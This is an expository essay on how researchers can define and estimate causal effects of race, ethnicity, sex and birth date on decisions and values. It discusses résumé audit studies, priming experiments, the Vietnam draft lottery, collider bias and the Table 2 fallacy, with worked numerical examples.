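Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, thinks both sides needlessly assume that an effect of race must hold everything else equal. He distinguishes membership of a group, which rests on descent, from the traits that are more common among its members. For example, a white person arrested in Brownsville is unusual but still white. Because membership doesn't depend on these traits, a researcher can combine either race with any set of them and then decide which combinations to compare.

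His basic quantity is

yᵢ(1, v) − yᵢ(0, v′)

where i is an observer making a decision, such as a prosecutor reading a file, 1 and 0 are the races of the two people the observer might encounter, and v and v′ are their other traits. The all-else-equal effect makes v and v′ the same. The within-race effect gives each race the traits that are typical of it. Between these two, a researcher can hold some traits fixed and let others vary.

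The choice can decide whom a study is about. In an experiment on French employers, Adida and colleagues compared Muslim and Christian job applicants of Senegalese origin. This isolated the effect of religion but left out the two groups the French debate is mostly about, Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin.

Leavitt reanalyses an experiment by Zárate and colleagues to find out whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates, which political scientists call coethnic preference. Hispanic adults in the United States heard a campaign speech by a fictional politician, introduced as either Josh Martin, who was white, or Josué Martínez, who was Latino. The speech was entirely in English, or included two sentences of Spanish in either an American or a native accent. The same actor recorded every version. Respondents then rated the candidate on an index from 0 to 1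 that combined trust, liking, intention to vote for him and feeling represented. These are the average ratings for the versions with Spanish:

| Candidate | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Anglo | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Hispanic | 0.49 | 0.62 |

Leavitt determined which accents were typical from data on candidates for the House of Representatives who had advertised in Spanish between 2010 and 2018. Of the 49 Anglo candidates, 96 percent used an American accent, and of the 77 Hispanic candidates, 83 percent used a native one. When he gave both candidates the same mixture of accents, the effect of being Hispanic was −0.01, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.03. When he gave each candidate the accents typical of their group, the effect was 0.10, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.15. The experiment therefore shows coethnic preference only if the effect of being Hispanic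 is defined to include the effect of typical accents.

The ratings in the table explain the difference. Respondents preferred a native accent whichever candidate had it, and hardly distinguished between the candidates once the accent was the same. Nearly all of the 0.10 therefore comes from the accent. It counts as an effect of ethnicity only if speaking Spanish like a native is part of what being Hispanic means, and Leavitt acknowledges that the data can't settle this. The null result also applies only to the speeches with Spanish in them. When the speech was entirely in English, respondents who took the candidate to be Hispanic because of his name and label rated him 0.14 higher than they would have if they had taken him to be white.

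### From the observer to the person observed

Leavitt describes his effects as "a counterfactual contrast for a fixed decision-maker, not a difference across people". Zárate and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent a recording of one candidate, so any respondent could just as well have heard the other without either candidate changing his ethnicity.

When the outcome is a person's values, the person who has the attribute also gives the answer. If i is a woman rating the importance of tradition, then yᵢ(1, v) and yᵢ(0, v′) are the ratings she would give as a member of one ethnic group and of another. This again raises the question of whether she could have belonged to the other group, a question that Leavitt's method avoids but does not answer.

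A researcher could still apply his two sets of weights to survey averages. Suppose that in two ethnic groups, people in the countryside rate tradition at 4.5 and people in cities rate it at 3.5. If 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B live in the countryside, the groups average 4.3 and 3.7. Letting residence vary with ethnicity gives a difference of 0.6, which is the unadjusted gap. Holding residence equal gives zero, which is the matched contrast. In Leavitt's experiment both figures are causal effects because chance decided which candidate and accent each respondent heard. Nobody assigned the people in this survey to an ethnic group or a place to live, and some may have stayed in their villages because they value tradition. So neither 0.6 nor zero can be read as an effect of ethnicity without further assumptions.

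Leavitt's effects do apply directly to the parents, teachers and employers who respond to a person's group. An experiment might show that teachers praise boys more than girls for competing. This would be evidence about one way values could come to differ, but researchers would still have to show that the praise changes what children care about.

Describing a group's values also requires choosing which traits to hold fixed, even when no causal claim is involved. Leavitt asks what a politician who represents a racial group is supposed to represent. It could be the group's actual median opinion or the median after adjusting for income. An experimenter can pair any name with any income on a job application, but some real people are both Black and middle-class, so a change in Black opinion also changes middle-class opinion. Someone who reports what group A thinks of tradition faces the same choice.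 The average of 4.3 describes the group as it lives now, while an average adjusted to the other group's places of residence would be 3.7 and describe a group A that mostly lived in cities.

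## Studying parts, signals and consequences of an attribute instead

Researchers often study something that is connected with an attribute but can vary, such as the signs by which other people recognise it, an experience that tends to come with it, or the living conditions that differ between groups. For example, the candidate in the campaign speech experiment could have spoken Spanish with a different accent, whether or not he could have had different ancestors. This approach makes the causal claims clearer, but they are no longer claims about the attribute itself, and drawing conclusions about the attribute from them takes further argument.

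### What other people perceive

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed studying perceptions of traits instead of the traits themselves. A defendant can't change his race, but a prosecutor could have perceived him as being of a different race. Their examples come from studies of race in death penalty decisions.

In a talk, *Potential Outcomes And Causal Effects of Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner (2007) described two advantages of studying perceptions of an attribute. Researchers can manipulate perceptions, and perceptions need not begin at birth. Schooling comes after an attribute fixed at conception, so it may be a mediator. But if the treatment begins when an employer first reads an application, the applicant's schooling comes before it, and the researcher can safely adjust for schooling.

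The best-known experiment of this kind is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented résumés, giving each a stereotypically white or Black name at random. The experiment therefore varied a signal of race rather than any person's race. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with white names and 6.45 percent of those with Black names.

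Why should a change of name tell us anything about race? The philosopher Naftali Weinberger thinks earlier accounts never explained this properly. An ideal intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes, but a name that had no connection with race would tell an employer nothing about race. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, therefore describes a different kind of change. If s(c) is the signal a person would give off as a member of category c, the experimenter compares

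Y(s(c)) − Y(s(c′))

where Y is the outcome and everything else on the résumé stays the same. The experimenter sets the name, but picks the two names to match what the applicant would plausibly have been called in each case. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose theirs from birth certificate data and then surveyed people about them. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African-American names, because respondents did not perceive them that way.

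Researchers can also study what happens when a signal is blocked, without changing how anyone looks. Weinberger discusses a study by Grogger and Ridgeway, who compared the racial disparity in police traffic stops by day with the disparity at night, when officers presumably can't see who is driving. A larger disparity by day would be evidence that officers take race into account.

Weinberger disagrees with Greiner and Rubin about what these experiments measure. He compares race with the authenticity of a painting. We could find out whether authenticity affects price by listing an original as a forgery, but buyers want an original, not just something labelled as one. Similarly, he thinks race is a status people have in a society, and a name is a more or less reliable sign of it. One consequence, which he admits is controversial, is that a white applicant rejected by an employer who mistook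 her for Black would not count as a victim of racial discrimination. On Greiner and Rubin's approach, the mistaken perception is the treatment, so her case is no different from any other.

On either view, the difference of 3.2 percentage points measures only part of the effect race might have on someone's chances of getting a job. The experiment holds qualifications fixed, so it leaves out earlier discrimination that may have denied a real applicant the chance to become qualified. It also depends on the names conveying only race. A name may suggest social class too, and Weinberger concedes that his method cannot separate class from race.

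The method works best when the employer has little else to go on. Some academics restaged the first presidential debate of 2016 with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, both copying the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience reacted more negatively to the male Clinton than they had to Clinton herself, and wondered why he smiled so much. Perhaps the actor should have smiled less, since people interpret a smile differently in a man. But then every gesture might need adjusting. Weinberger thinks that once the list of adjustments becomes open-ended, "how would Clinton have been treated as a man?" is hard to distinguish from "how are male politicians treated?"

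### Why perception does not carry over to values

An employer can be wrong about an applicant's sex, but a woman answering a survey about her own values knows her sex. We could instead study how the people who influenced her perceived her sex, but it is unclear which people to study. Greiner (2006), in *Causation and Manipulation, V*, says the approach works when we can identify a specific actor, such as a jury or a firm. He thinks it fails for "the public" or for all employers in the United States, because we can no longer say when the treatment begins. People form their values over decades among parents, teachers, friends and colleagues, who are much more like the public than like a jury.

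Choosing the parents as the specific actor would lose the advantage of timing, because parents usually know their child's sex by the time of birth. The treatment would then begin at birth, and nearly everything in a survey would again come after it.

In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner gives an example about preferences that shows the same difficulty. A university gives women's sports teams less money because its female students are less interested in sport. If we don't hold the university responsible for anything that happened before the students arrived, we can take their interest as given and adjust for it. But earlier stereotyping probably shaped that interest, and if we want the university to counteract that influence, we can't adjust for interest. For someone studying values, the interest is the outcome, so considering only what happens after students arrive would leave out most of what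 produced it.

### Reminding people of their own group

When studying a person's own values, the nearest equivalent to changing the name on a résumé is to vary an identity's salience, meaning how much the person is thinking about it. Researchers can do this with a reminder, which psychologists call a prime. The main example in economics is *Social Identity and Preferences* (Benjamin, Choi and Strickland, 2008; final version 2010). Some participants answered questions that brought their ethnicity, race or gender to mind, while others answered neutral ones. They then chose between a smaller sum sooner and a larger one later, which measured patience, and made other choices that measured willingness to take risks.

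Benjamin and his co-authors assume that a choice is a compromise between personal preference and what the group's norm prescribes:

x = (1 − w)x₀ + wx_g

Here x₀ is what the person would choose if the norm had no influence, x_g is what the norm prescribes, and w is the weight the person gives the norm. A reminder increases w by some amount Δ, which moves the choice by Δ(x_g − x₀). The direction of the change therefore shows whether the norm prescribes more or less than the person would otherwise choose.

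The size of the change is a poor guide to how much the norm matters outside the laboratory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that x₀ is 5 and x_g is 7 on a scale of patience. If the reminder raises the weight from 0.2 to 0.3, the choice moves from 5.4 to 5.6. If it raises the weight from 0.6 to 0.7, the choice moves from 6.2 to 6.4. The measured change is 0.2 in both cases, although before the reminder the norm was adding 0.4 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. x₀ may itself reflect a childhood in the group, and a reminder given to an adult cannot undo that influence.

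In the 2010 version, Asian-American participants made more patient choices when their ethnicity was salient. Non-immigrant Black participants also became more patient when their race was salient, but Black immigrants did not. Making gender salient had no effect on patience or risk-taking. Gender could still influence these preferences, though. On the model above, people may already think about their gender so much that a few questions add nothing to w.

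There are good reasons to doubt the positive results. In the 2008 draft, the headline finding for non-immigrant Black participants was that they became more averse to risk rather than more patient. The study tested two outcomes for Asian-Americans, for both groups of Black participants and for gender, which makes at least eight comparisons. If nothing had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 34 percent chance of at least one result significant at the 5 percent level. More importantly, Fiala and colleagues repeated the study with new data in 2026. The entry *Social Identity and Preferences* in FORRT's atlas of replications records the outcome as failed because the main results "were not robust to the new data".

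That replication belonged to SCORE, a large programme testing the credibility of social science. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 49 percent of the 164 papers tested replicated by the most common criterion. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026). One failed replication doesn't prove that reminders of ethnicity have no effect on patience, but it leaves little reason to believe that they do. Researchers had already objected to priming by 2016, when Cohn and Maréchal discussed their objections in *Priming in Economics*, a review of the method, which was still becoming more popular.

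Even a successful replication would have limited use here. The experimenters varied what existing members of the groups were thinking about and measured their choices about money shortly afterwards. The results could be evidence that a group's norms influence its members' decisions, but they could not show how patient an Asian-American participant would have been, or which goals she would have treated as guiding principles in her life, if she had belonged to another group.

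### Parts of an attribute

In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (2016), the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow propose separating race into its elements, some of which they think can be changed even if the whole can't. Wasow (2015), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox*, quotes a summary that lists skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status as examples.

Sen and Wasow recommend looking for an element that is relevant to the question, closely tied to race and open to change. Surnames fit this description well. According to the lecture slides *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025), about 90 percent of people called Washington are Black and 98 percent of those called Yoder are white, yet anyone can put a different surname on a letter. Sen and Wasow describe two designs: exposing people to a racial cue, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did, or comparing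 members of the same group who differ in one element.

Comparisons within a group are more promising for studying values, because the people whose circumstances differ are also the ones who answer the survey. Suppose a city allocates flats by lottery, and some families from an ethnic minority get flats in a district where most neighbours belong to their group, while others get flats elsewhere. If the children of the families in that district rate tradition higher than the other children do twenty years later, the neighbourhood is a plausible cause, and we can conclude this without imagining the children with different ancestors.

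Critics doubt that such a study varies a part of race. Weinberger objects that a name on a résumé is a sign of race, not a part of it, and that calling it a part doesn't explain why the experimenters chose Lakisha over some other unusual name. Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won’t Cooperate with Reality*, endorses the general idea but suspects that researchers change the conditions under which people encounter race rather than race or its elements. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would add that the elements get their meaning from one another. These objections affect what we call the result more than whether it is true. If the lottery was fair, the neighbourhood caused the difference, whether or not we count it as part of the children's ethnicity.

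A more serious problem is that the effects of an attribute's parts may not add up to the effect of the whole. In an invented example, minority children who speak their group's language at home and live among other members of the group rate tradition at 4.0 on average.

| Home language | Neighbourhood | Average rating of tradition |
|---|---|---|
| minority | minority | 4.0 |
| majority | minority | 3.9 |
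| minority | majority | 3.9 |
| majority | majority | 3.3 |

A study of language in minority neighbourhoods would find an effect of 0.1, and so would a study of neighbourhood among families who speak the minority language. Changing both lowers the rating by 0.7, perhaps because either the language or the neighbours alone can keep children in touch with the group's customs. A researcher who added the separate effects would get 0.2 and conclude that ethnicity hardly matters.

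The importance of an element also varies between countries. Wasow and Sen's slides cite research in which skin tone explained more of the economic differences between people in Haiti than ethnic and racial categories did, while the categories played a larger role in Guatemala. These are associations with economic outcomes, but there is no reason to expect effects on values to vary less.

### A younger brother

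Part of a child's upbringing sometimes varies by chance, without an experimenter assigning it. Brenøe (2019), in *Brothers Increase Women’s Gender Conformity*, used Danish population records to ask whether growing up with a brother makes a woman follow a more traditional path. She compared 53,014 first-born women whose next sibling was a brother with 50,757 whose next sibling was a sister. The women were born between 1962 and 1975, and their next sibling was born within four years of them.

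Restricting the comparison to the second child is essential because parents who want a son may keep having children until they get one, so the final mix of brothers and sisters partly reflects what the parents value. Parents who decide to have a second child don't yet know its sex. As this would suggest, the two groups of women had parents of almost identical age and education. The families later differed a little, since parents of two girls were more likely to have a third child, but Brenøe found no sign that family size explained her results.

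| Outcome, ages 31 to 40 | Women with a sister | Women with a brother | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men as a share of workers in own occupation | 33.6% | 33.2% | 71.6% |
| Share of years in a high-skilled science or technology occupation | 5.2% | 4.8% | 14.2% |

After adjustment for background, having a brother reduced the share of men in a woman's occupation by about 1.2 percent of its level, with a standard error of 0.5. Women with brothers also had partners in more male-dominated occupations and lost more earnings after the birth of their first child. The effects are real but tiny. The difference in the table's first row is 0.4 percentage points, about a hundredth of the gap between women and men.

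Brenøe attributes these effects mainly to parents. In survey data, parents with a child of each sex divided their time more by gender, with mothers spending more of it with daughters and fathers with sons. When parents lived apart, a girl with a brother was about twice as likely as a girl with a sister to live with her mother while her sibling lived with the father. The effect on occupation came from families in which the father had worked more than the mother. It was close to zero in the one-third of families where parents had divided work most equally.

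The study varied one experience among people who were all women, so it is evidence that a gendered upbringing matters, which is one way sex could affect a person's life, but it is not an estimate of the effect of sex. We can't get that estimate by scaling up the result either, because having a younger brother is a small part of being raised as a girl, and the women with sisters were raised as girls too. Brenøe also measured the women's careers and partners, but not what they said was important to them. A girl who spends more time with her mother might become a nurse because she has come to care more about helping people, or because she has learned what her mother knows about nursing.

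The study nevertheless makes Holland's rule look strange, because it is hard to see why a boy's sex could influence his sister's career but not his own. When the second child was conceived, chance determined whether the older girl would have a brother or a sister. For her, this event could have gone differently, so it can be a cause of her choice of career. The same event determined the younger child's sex, which Holland says cannot cause anything in that child's own life.

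### Birth date and the draft lottery

Birth date is an immutable attribute, and it had a large effect on the political views of some American men. On 1 December 1969, officials drew capsules containing the 366 possible birthdays to decide the order in which men born between 1944 and 1950 would be called up for military service during the Vietnam War. They drew 14 September first and 8 June last. The government stopped at number 195, so men with higher numbers were not called.

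The political scientists Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker used the lottery as an experiment in *Caught in the Draft* (2011). Their data came from a panel survey of members of the high school class of 1965, first conducted four years before the draw and repeated afterwards. Men with low numbers became more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic than men with high ones. They were also more likely to abandon the party they had identified with at school. The lottery number made more difference to the political attitudes Erikson and Stoker examined than that early party identification did, and traces of its effect remained in interviews in the 1990s. Military service did not explain the effect, which suggests that being at risk of the draft was enough to cause it.

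The draw was not perfectly random. Officials mixed the capsules poorly, so dates late in the year tended to get low numbers, and 26 of the 31 dates in December were among the first 195 drawn. This would bias the results only if men born late in the year already differed politically from other men. That seems unlikely, and researchers can check it using the 1965 interviews.

A man born on 14 September could easily have been born on another day, which would have given him a different draft lottery number and perhaps different opinions about the war. On Pearl's or Woodward's account, his birth date would then be a cause of his opinions. Someone who follows Holland would say that the lottery number was the treatment and that the birth date only determined who received it. People on either side would calculate the same effect from the same survey.

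They would also have to agree that the effect depended entirely on an institution. If officials had mixed the capsules differently, a man born on 14 September might have had number 300. Women born on that day had no number, and neither did men born on that day in Canada. The effect of being born on 14 September is therefore limited to American men of certain ages under the result of one draw, and a researcher could not discover it in one country and apply it in another.

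Effects of sex or ethnicity on values could be partly like this. If men care more about power because employers reward ambition more in men, then being male affects how much a particular man values power, but the effect would disappear if employers stopped doing this. A claim about an attribute's effect can therefore be true even though the effect depends on an institution. The lottery was unusually simple because we know the rule that linked birthdays to risk, and chance produced that rule, whereas the effects of sex and ethnicity depend on unwritten rules applied by thousands of people.

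Opposition to a particular war is also an attitude to a policy rather than a value. A man might come to oppose the war because he was afraid for himself, without changing his basic priorities. Men's move away from their childhood party and the effects that remained in the 1990s suggest a broader change, but Erikson and Stoker did not measure values in Schwartz's sense.

### The gap that would remain

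Social scientists more often have survey data than a lottery. They may fit a regression that predicts an outcome from race and other variables, then report the coefficient on race as "the effect of race". *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions* (VanderWeele and Robinson, 2013) offers two interpretations of that coefficient, which require very different assumptions.

On the weaker reading, nobody's race has to change. The coefficient is the gap between groups that would remain if we gave them the same distribution of socioeconomic conditions early in life. With V for a rating and s for childhood conditions, the gap that remains between groups A and B if group A has group B's childhoods is

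Σ [E(V | A, s) − E(V | B, s)] × P(s | B)

where the sum runs over the different childhood conditions. Consider some invented ratings of security in two ethnic groups.

| Childhood | Share of group A | Rating in group A | Share of group B | Rating in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| poor | 60% | 5.0 | 20% | 4.8 |
| comfortable | 40% | 4.4 | 80% | 4.2 |

Group A averages 4.76 and group B averages 4.32, a gap of 0.44. If only 20 percent of group A had grown up poor, its average would be 4.52. Equal rates of childhood poverty would therefore remove 0.24 of the gap and leave 0.20. A regression adjusting for childhood poverty would also give a group coefficient of 0.20.

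This calculation assumes that poverty makes people within each group rate security higher. Suppose half of the 0.6 difference between poor and comfortable childhoods in group A comes from something else, such as fleeing a war, which left families poor and their children anxious about safety. Raising a family's income would not remove the memory of the war. Equal childhood incomes would then reduce the gap by only 0.12, leaving 0.32. So even the weaker reading needs a causal assumption, but the assumption is about poverty, which governments can change, rather than ethnicity.

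The remaining 0.20 includes everything else that differs between the groups, such as religion, region and the way people use a rating scale, so it is not the effect of ethnicity. The 0.24 may also be related to ethnicity, since discrimination against the parents may be why so many children in group A grew up poor.

VanderWeele and Robinson's stronger reading comes closer to a claim about the attribute. On this reading, the coefficient is the joint effect of skin colour, parental skin colour, genetic background and cultural context. Researchers who use it must regard all of these as hypothetically changeable, and must have controlled adequately for factors that affect both these components and the outcome. Including parental skin colour makes sense because how people treated a woman's parents will have affected her childhood.

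For values, both demands are hard to meet. A change in genetic background large enough to matter might require different ancestors, which again raises the question of whether the woman would still be the same person. Cultural context is easier to change, for instance through adoption into a family of another group, but it includes the values of the people who raise the child, and those may account for nearly all of the effect. Researchers would have something close to an effect of race as people ordinarily understand it, but they would not know which component produced it.

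Researchers can also adjust for adult income and education, and VanderWeele and Robinson explain how to divide a disparity into the part that equalising them would remove and the part that would remain. This is riskier for values than for many other outcomes. Someone who cares a lot about power may seek promotion and earn more, so adult income is partly a consequence of the value. Suppose every extra 10,000 dollars of income goes with a rating of power 0.2 points higher, only because people who value power earn more. The regression would wrongly predict that equalising incomes between two groups narrows the gap in their power ratings. Childhood poverty is a safer variable to equalise, because a child's values can hardly have affected what the parents earned before the child was born.

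## What survey comparisons can and cannot show

Most of what researchers know about how demographic attributes relate to values comes from surveys without random assignment. How much these surveys can show about causes depends largely on how people come to have the attribute, and they can show the most about sex.

### Sex as the best case

Chance mostly determines a child's sex at conception, so the raw difference between men's and women's answers should be close to the total effect of chromosomal sex. *Sex differences in systemic metabolites at four life stages*, a study of blood chemistry, applies the same reasoning to body mass index, social position and behaviour, which cannot influence a person's sex because they come after it is determined.

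Sperm carry X and Y chromosomes equally often, and *Observable variations in human sex ratio at birth* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that male and female embryos are equally common at conception. But some embryos die before birth, so the ratio among newborns can depend on the mother's circumstances. The study examined more than three million births each in the United States and Sweden. Season and temperature made no difference, but levels of several pollutants were associated with small differences in the share of boys.

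Differences this small could hardly distort a survey. Suppose 51.7 percent of babies are boys in clean districts and 50.7 percent in polluted ones, with half of all births in each type of district. Suppose also that growing up in a clean district raises a person's rating of power by half a point. Men would then be one percentage point more likely than women to have grown up in a clean district, which would add 0.005 points to the gap between their average ratings. Schwartz and Rubel found a gap for power equivalent to about a third of a point.

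A 2025 Harvard study of more than 146,000 pregnancies among 58,000 American nurses seemed to challenge the idea that sex at birth is random (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Biological sex at birth isn't random, study finds*). Mothers of three or more children had all boys or all girls more often than chance would predict. This was slightly more common among women who started having children after 28, and it was also associated with two genes.

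*Sex at birth could well be a biological coin toss* (Lok and Schnitzer, 2025) attributes the excess to parents' decisions about whether to have more children. In the same data, 42.6 percent of families whose first two children were of the same sex had a third, compared with 35.4 percent of families with one of each, so families that began with two boys or two girls are overrepresented among larger families. If each birth were an independent draw with a 51.6 percent chance of a boy, and the children's sexes did not affect whether parents had more, the first three children would be of the same sex in 25.1 percent of families with at least three. Lok and Schnitzer's adjustment for the parents' decisions raises that prediction to 27.4 percent, compared with an actual figure of 27.5 percent.

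The economist Emily Oster, in *What the Data Says About Predicting Baby's Biological Sex*, also doubts the finding. The Harvard team's model implied a 61 percent chance of another boy after three boys, but the data contained only 145 cases of a mother having another child after three boys in a row. A Swedish study of 4.7 million births found no correlation between the sexes of siblings. Real differences in the sex ratio between groups of mothers mostly seem to be below half a percentage point, so detecting them takes an enormous sample.

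Even if the Harvard finding were right, it would matter little for surveys of values. If older mothers tend to have children of only one sex, but have all girls about as often as all boys, men are no more likely than women to have had an older mother. In that case, maternal age could not confound a comparison of men with women.

Sex-selective abortion is a more serious problem, because it makes a child's sex depend on what the parents value. Naturally, about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. According to The Economist's *The stunning decline of the preference for having boys* (2025), the number of boys per 100 girls reached 115.7 in South Korea in 1990 and 117.8 in China in 2006. South Korea's ratio later returned to normal, the article reports. Pew Research Center cites a UN estimate that 142.6 million females went "missing" worldwide between 1970 and 2020 because of sex-selective abortion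 or neglect. *Changes in sex ratio at birth among immigrant groups in Sweden* cites earlier findings that the excess of boys is more common at third and later births to couples who have had only daughters.

Suppose traditional parents have 120 boys for every 100 girls, other parents have 105, and each group has half of the children. About 51.6 percent of men and 48.2 percent of women would then have traditional parents. If having such parents makes a person 40 percentage points more likely to endorse some value, the share of men who endorse it will be about 1.3 points higher than the share of women, even if sex has no effect. This error is small, but it matters if the true effect is only two or three points.

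Non-response can distort a comparison more. *Study design and characteristics of the Luxembourg European Health Examination Survey (EHES-LUX)* reports response rates of 27.6 percent for men and 31.9 percent for women. The lower rate among men is a problem only if the men who answer differ from the men who don't. Suppose half of each sex cares a lot about helping others. Among women, 32 percent respond whether or not they care. Among men, 36 percent of those who care and 19 percent of the rest respond. The survey would find that 65 percent of men and 50 percent of women care about helping others. Survey organisations often weight the answers so that each sex counts in proportion to its share of the population. This would not help, because it corrects the number of men without changing which men answered.

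Researchers can check for this using genetic data. Boys and girls are equally likely to inherit any given variant outside the X and Y chromosomes, so each of these variants should be about equally common in men and women. *Genetic analyses identify widespread sex-differential participation bias* compared about 3.3 million people and found more than 158 places on these other chromosomes where variants were more common in one sex, apparently because different kinds of men and women join genetic studies. For example, a variant that raises body mass index was slightly more common among the men. Later studies have weakened this evidence. *Amplification is the primary mode of gene-by-sex interaction in complex human traits* cites one study of UK Biobank, a large British health database, that found no sex-specific genetic influence on participation, and another that traced many of the apparent differences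 to a laboratory artefact.

### Ancestry comes with a family

Children are not randomly assigned to parents, and along with their ancestry, parents usually pass on a religion, a language, some amount of money and a place to live. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) treats birth sex as roughly random in a whole country's population, but does not treat race this way. A child's race at birth is correlated with the family's education, social position and neighbourhood, which are likely to affect almost anything a researcher measures later.

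If a researcher adjusts a sex difference in values for the parents' income, the difference should barely change, because sons and daughters have equally rich parents on average. If it changes a lot, something is probably wrong with the sample. But a difference between ethnic groups can shrink, grow or reverse with each fact about the parents that she adjusts for, and she has no similar way to tell when to stop.

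She also has to decide which of these facts are confounders and which are part of the attribute. Suppose one group is poorer because employers discriminated against its members' grandparents. If she thinks of race as a social position with a history, the poverty is part of what she is studying and she should not adjust for it. If she thinks of race as inherited biology, the poverty is a confounder and she should. Fawkes and colleagues consider adding the parents' race to the causal graph, but the same problem then arises for the parents, whose race was correlated with the conditions in which they grew up. VanderWeele and Robinson avoid the problem with a weaker reading, in which the result is the gap that would remain if childhood conditions were equal, not the effect of race.

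### What matching on education does

Researchers who compare men and women often match them on education, even though education can't confound the comparison. An invented population shows what can happen. Half of its members are women. Half of the men and half of the women had a liberal upbringing, which the survey does not record. Sex and upbringing both affect who goes to college:

| | Without a liberal upbringing | With a liberal upbringing |
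|---|---|---|
| Men who go to college | 40% | 80% |
| Women who go to college | 10% | 50% |

In a hypothetical population, a person's chance of endorsing a certain value is 20 percent, plus 40 percentage points if they had a liberal upbringing and 20 if they went to college. Sex is not part of this rule, so it has no direct effect on that chance.

Being a woman does have a total effect, because 60 percent of men go to college and only 30 percent of women do. Endorsement of the value is 20 + 40 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.6 = 52 percent among men and 20 + 40 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.3 = 46 percent among women. Being a woman therefore lowers endorsement by 6 points, and the raw difference in a representative survey would also be −6 points.

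Now compare people with the same education. The table shows 200 men and 200 women.

| Group | People | Of whom liberal upbringing | Endorse the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male graduates | 120 | 80 (66.7%) | 40 + 40 × 0.667 = 66.7% |
| Female graduates | 60 | 50 (83.3%) | 40 + 40 × 0.833 = 73.3% |
| Men without college | 80 | 20 (25.0%) | 20 + 40 × 0.250 = 30.0% |
| Women without college | 140 | 50 (35.7%) | 20 + 40 × 0.357 = 34.3% |

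Women endorse the value more often than men, by 6.7 points among graduates and 4.3 points among non-graduates. A linear regression on sex and college would combine these differences into a coefficient of +5.3 for being a woman. The total effect is −6 and the direct effect is zero, so the matched contrast equals neither effect and has the opposite sign to the total effect.

This happens because sex and upbringing both affect who goes to college, which makes college a collider. Few women got to college without a liberal upbringing, so that upbringing was more common among female graduates than among male graduates. Many women with a liberal upbringing still did not go, so it was also more common among women without a degree than among men without one. If the survey had recorded upbringing, a researcher could have matched on that too and found the direct effect of zero. In a real population,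 she would have to think of everything that influences both college and the value.

She could not tell from the survey that anything was missing. *Epidemiology of exposure to mixtures* (2020) shows that different causal graphs can produce exactly the same raw and adjusted results. Here, a rival model could leave out upbringing and let a person's chance of endorsing the value depend only on sex and college, using the percentages in the last column. Being a woman would then have a direct effect of +6.7 points among graduates and +4.3 among the others, and the survey data would be identical. But the models differ on what would happen if everyone went to college. In the original model, 60 percent of both sexes would endorse the value. In the rival, 66.7 percent of men and 73.3 percent of women would. Both models give a total effect of −6, which is a good reason to prefer the raw difference when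 the attribute is sex.

Matching on family size can cause the same problem, as Lok and Schnitzer's explanation of the Harvard data suggests. In a hypothetical group of 800 couples, half stop having children as soon as they have a son. Half of the other couples stop after one child, whatever its sex. There will be 300 only sons, 200 of whom have parents who were set on having a boy, and 100 only daughters, none of whom have such parents. The sex of every firstborn child was random, but comparing only sons with only daughters means comparing different kinds of families.

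### One regression, several attributes

When a regression includes many of the attributes that surveys record, it is a mistake to read every coefficient as the total effect of its attribute, because a coefficient can leave out effects that work through the other attributes. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) named this mistake after the table where medical papers usually print the coefficients. Their example is a study of HIV infection and the risk of stroke that adjusts for smoking and age. If smoking and age affect the chance of infection, and there are no other confounders, the coefficient for HIV is a total effect. The coefficient for smoking leaves out any effect that smoking has by making infection more likely, and the coefficient for age leaves out any effect that works through smoking or infection.

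The same thing happens in the college example, even if the survey records upbringing and the regression recovers the rule exactly.

| Attribute | Coefficient | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 0 | −6 |
| Liberal upbringing | +40 | +48 |
| College | +20 | +20 |

A liberal upbringing makes both men and women 40 points more likely to go to college. College has an effect of 20 points, so upbringing has an indirect effect of 8 points through college (40 percent of 20). Adding its direct effect of 40 points gives a total effect of 48. The regression gives the total effect only for college, because college comes last in the causal order. To estimate the total effect of upbringing, a researcher has to leave college out, and then the model no longer gives the effect of college.

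The coefficients can also be confounded to different degrees. Westreich and Greenland add an unrecorded factor that affects both smoking and stroke. The HIV estimate is still correct, because adjusting for smoking blocks the only path through which this factor could distort it. The smoking estimate is now confounded. So is the age estimate, because age and the unrecorded factor both affect smoking, and adjusting for smoking creates an association between them. In the college example, leaving out upbringing raises the coefficient for college from 20 to 37.8.

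Westreich and Greenland recommend a separate model for each total effect, with its own adjustments. Many researchers still don't do this. *On the uses and abuses of regression models* (2023) identifies the fallacy in several published medical studies, including one on brain injury and dementia that had adjusted properly for its main question. A study of race and mortality had adjusted for patients' other illnesses, which come after race and may partly explain the disparity. Anyone who computes a matched contrast for each attribute in a survey while holding all the others fixed makes the same mistake, even without running a regression.

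### Attributes that result from values

Like adult income, other attributes that people can change may result from their values. Suppose that being male raises the share of people who value power from 40 to 60 percent. Suppose also that half of those who value power become managers, compared with a tenth of the others, and that being a manager doesn't affect anyone's values. In a survey, 83 percent of managers will value power, compared with 36 percent of other people. Someone who attributes this 47-point difference to the job will be wrong about all of it.

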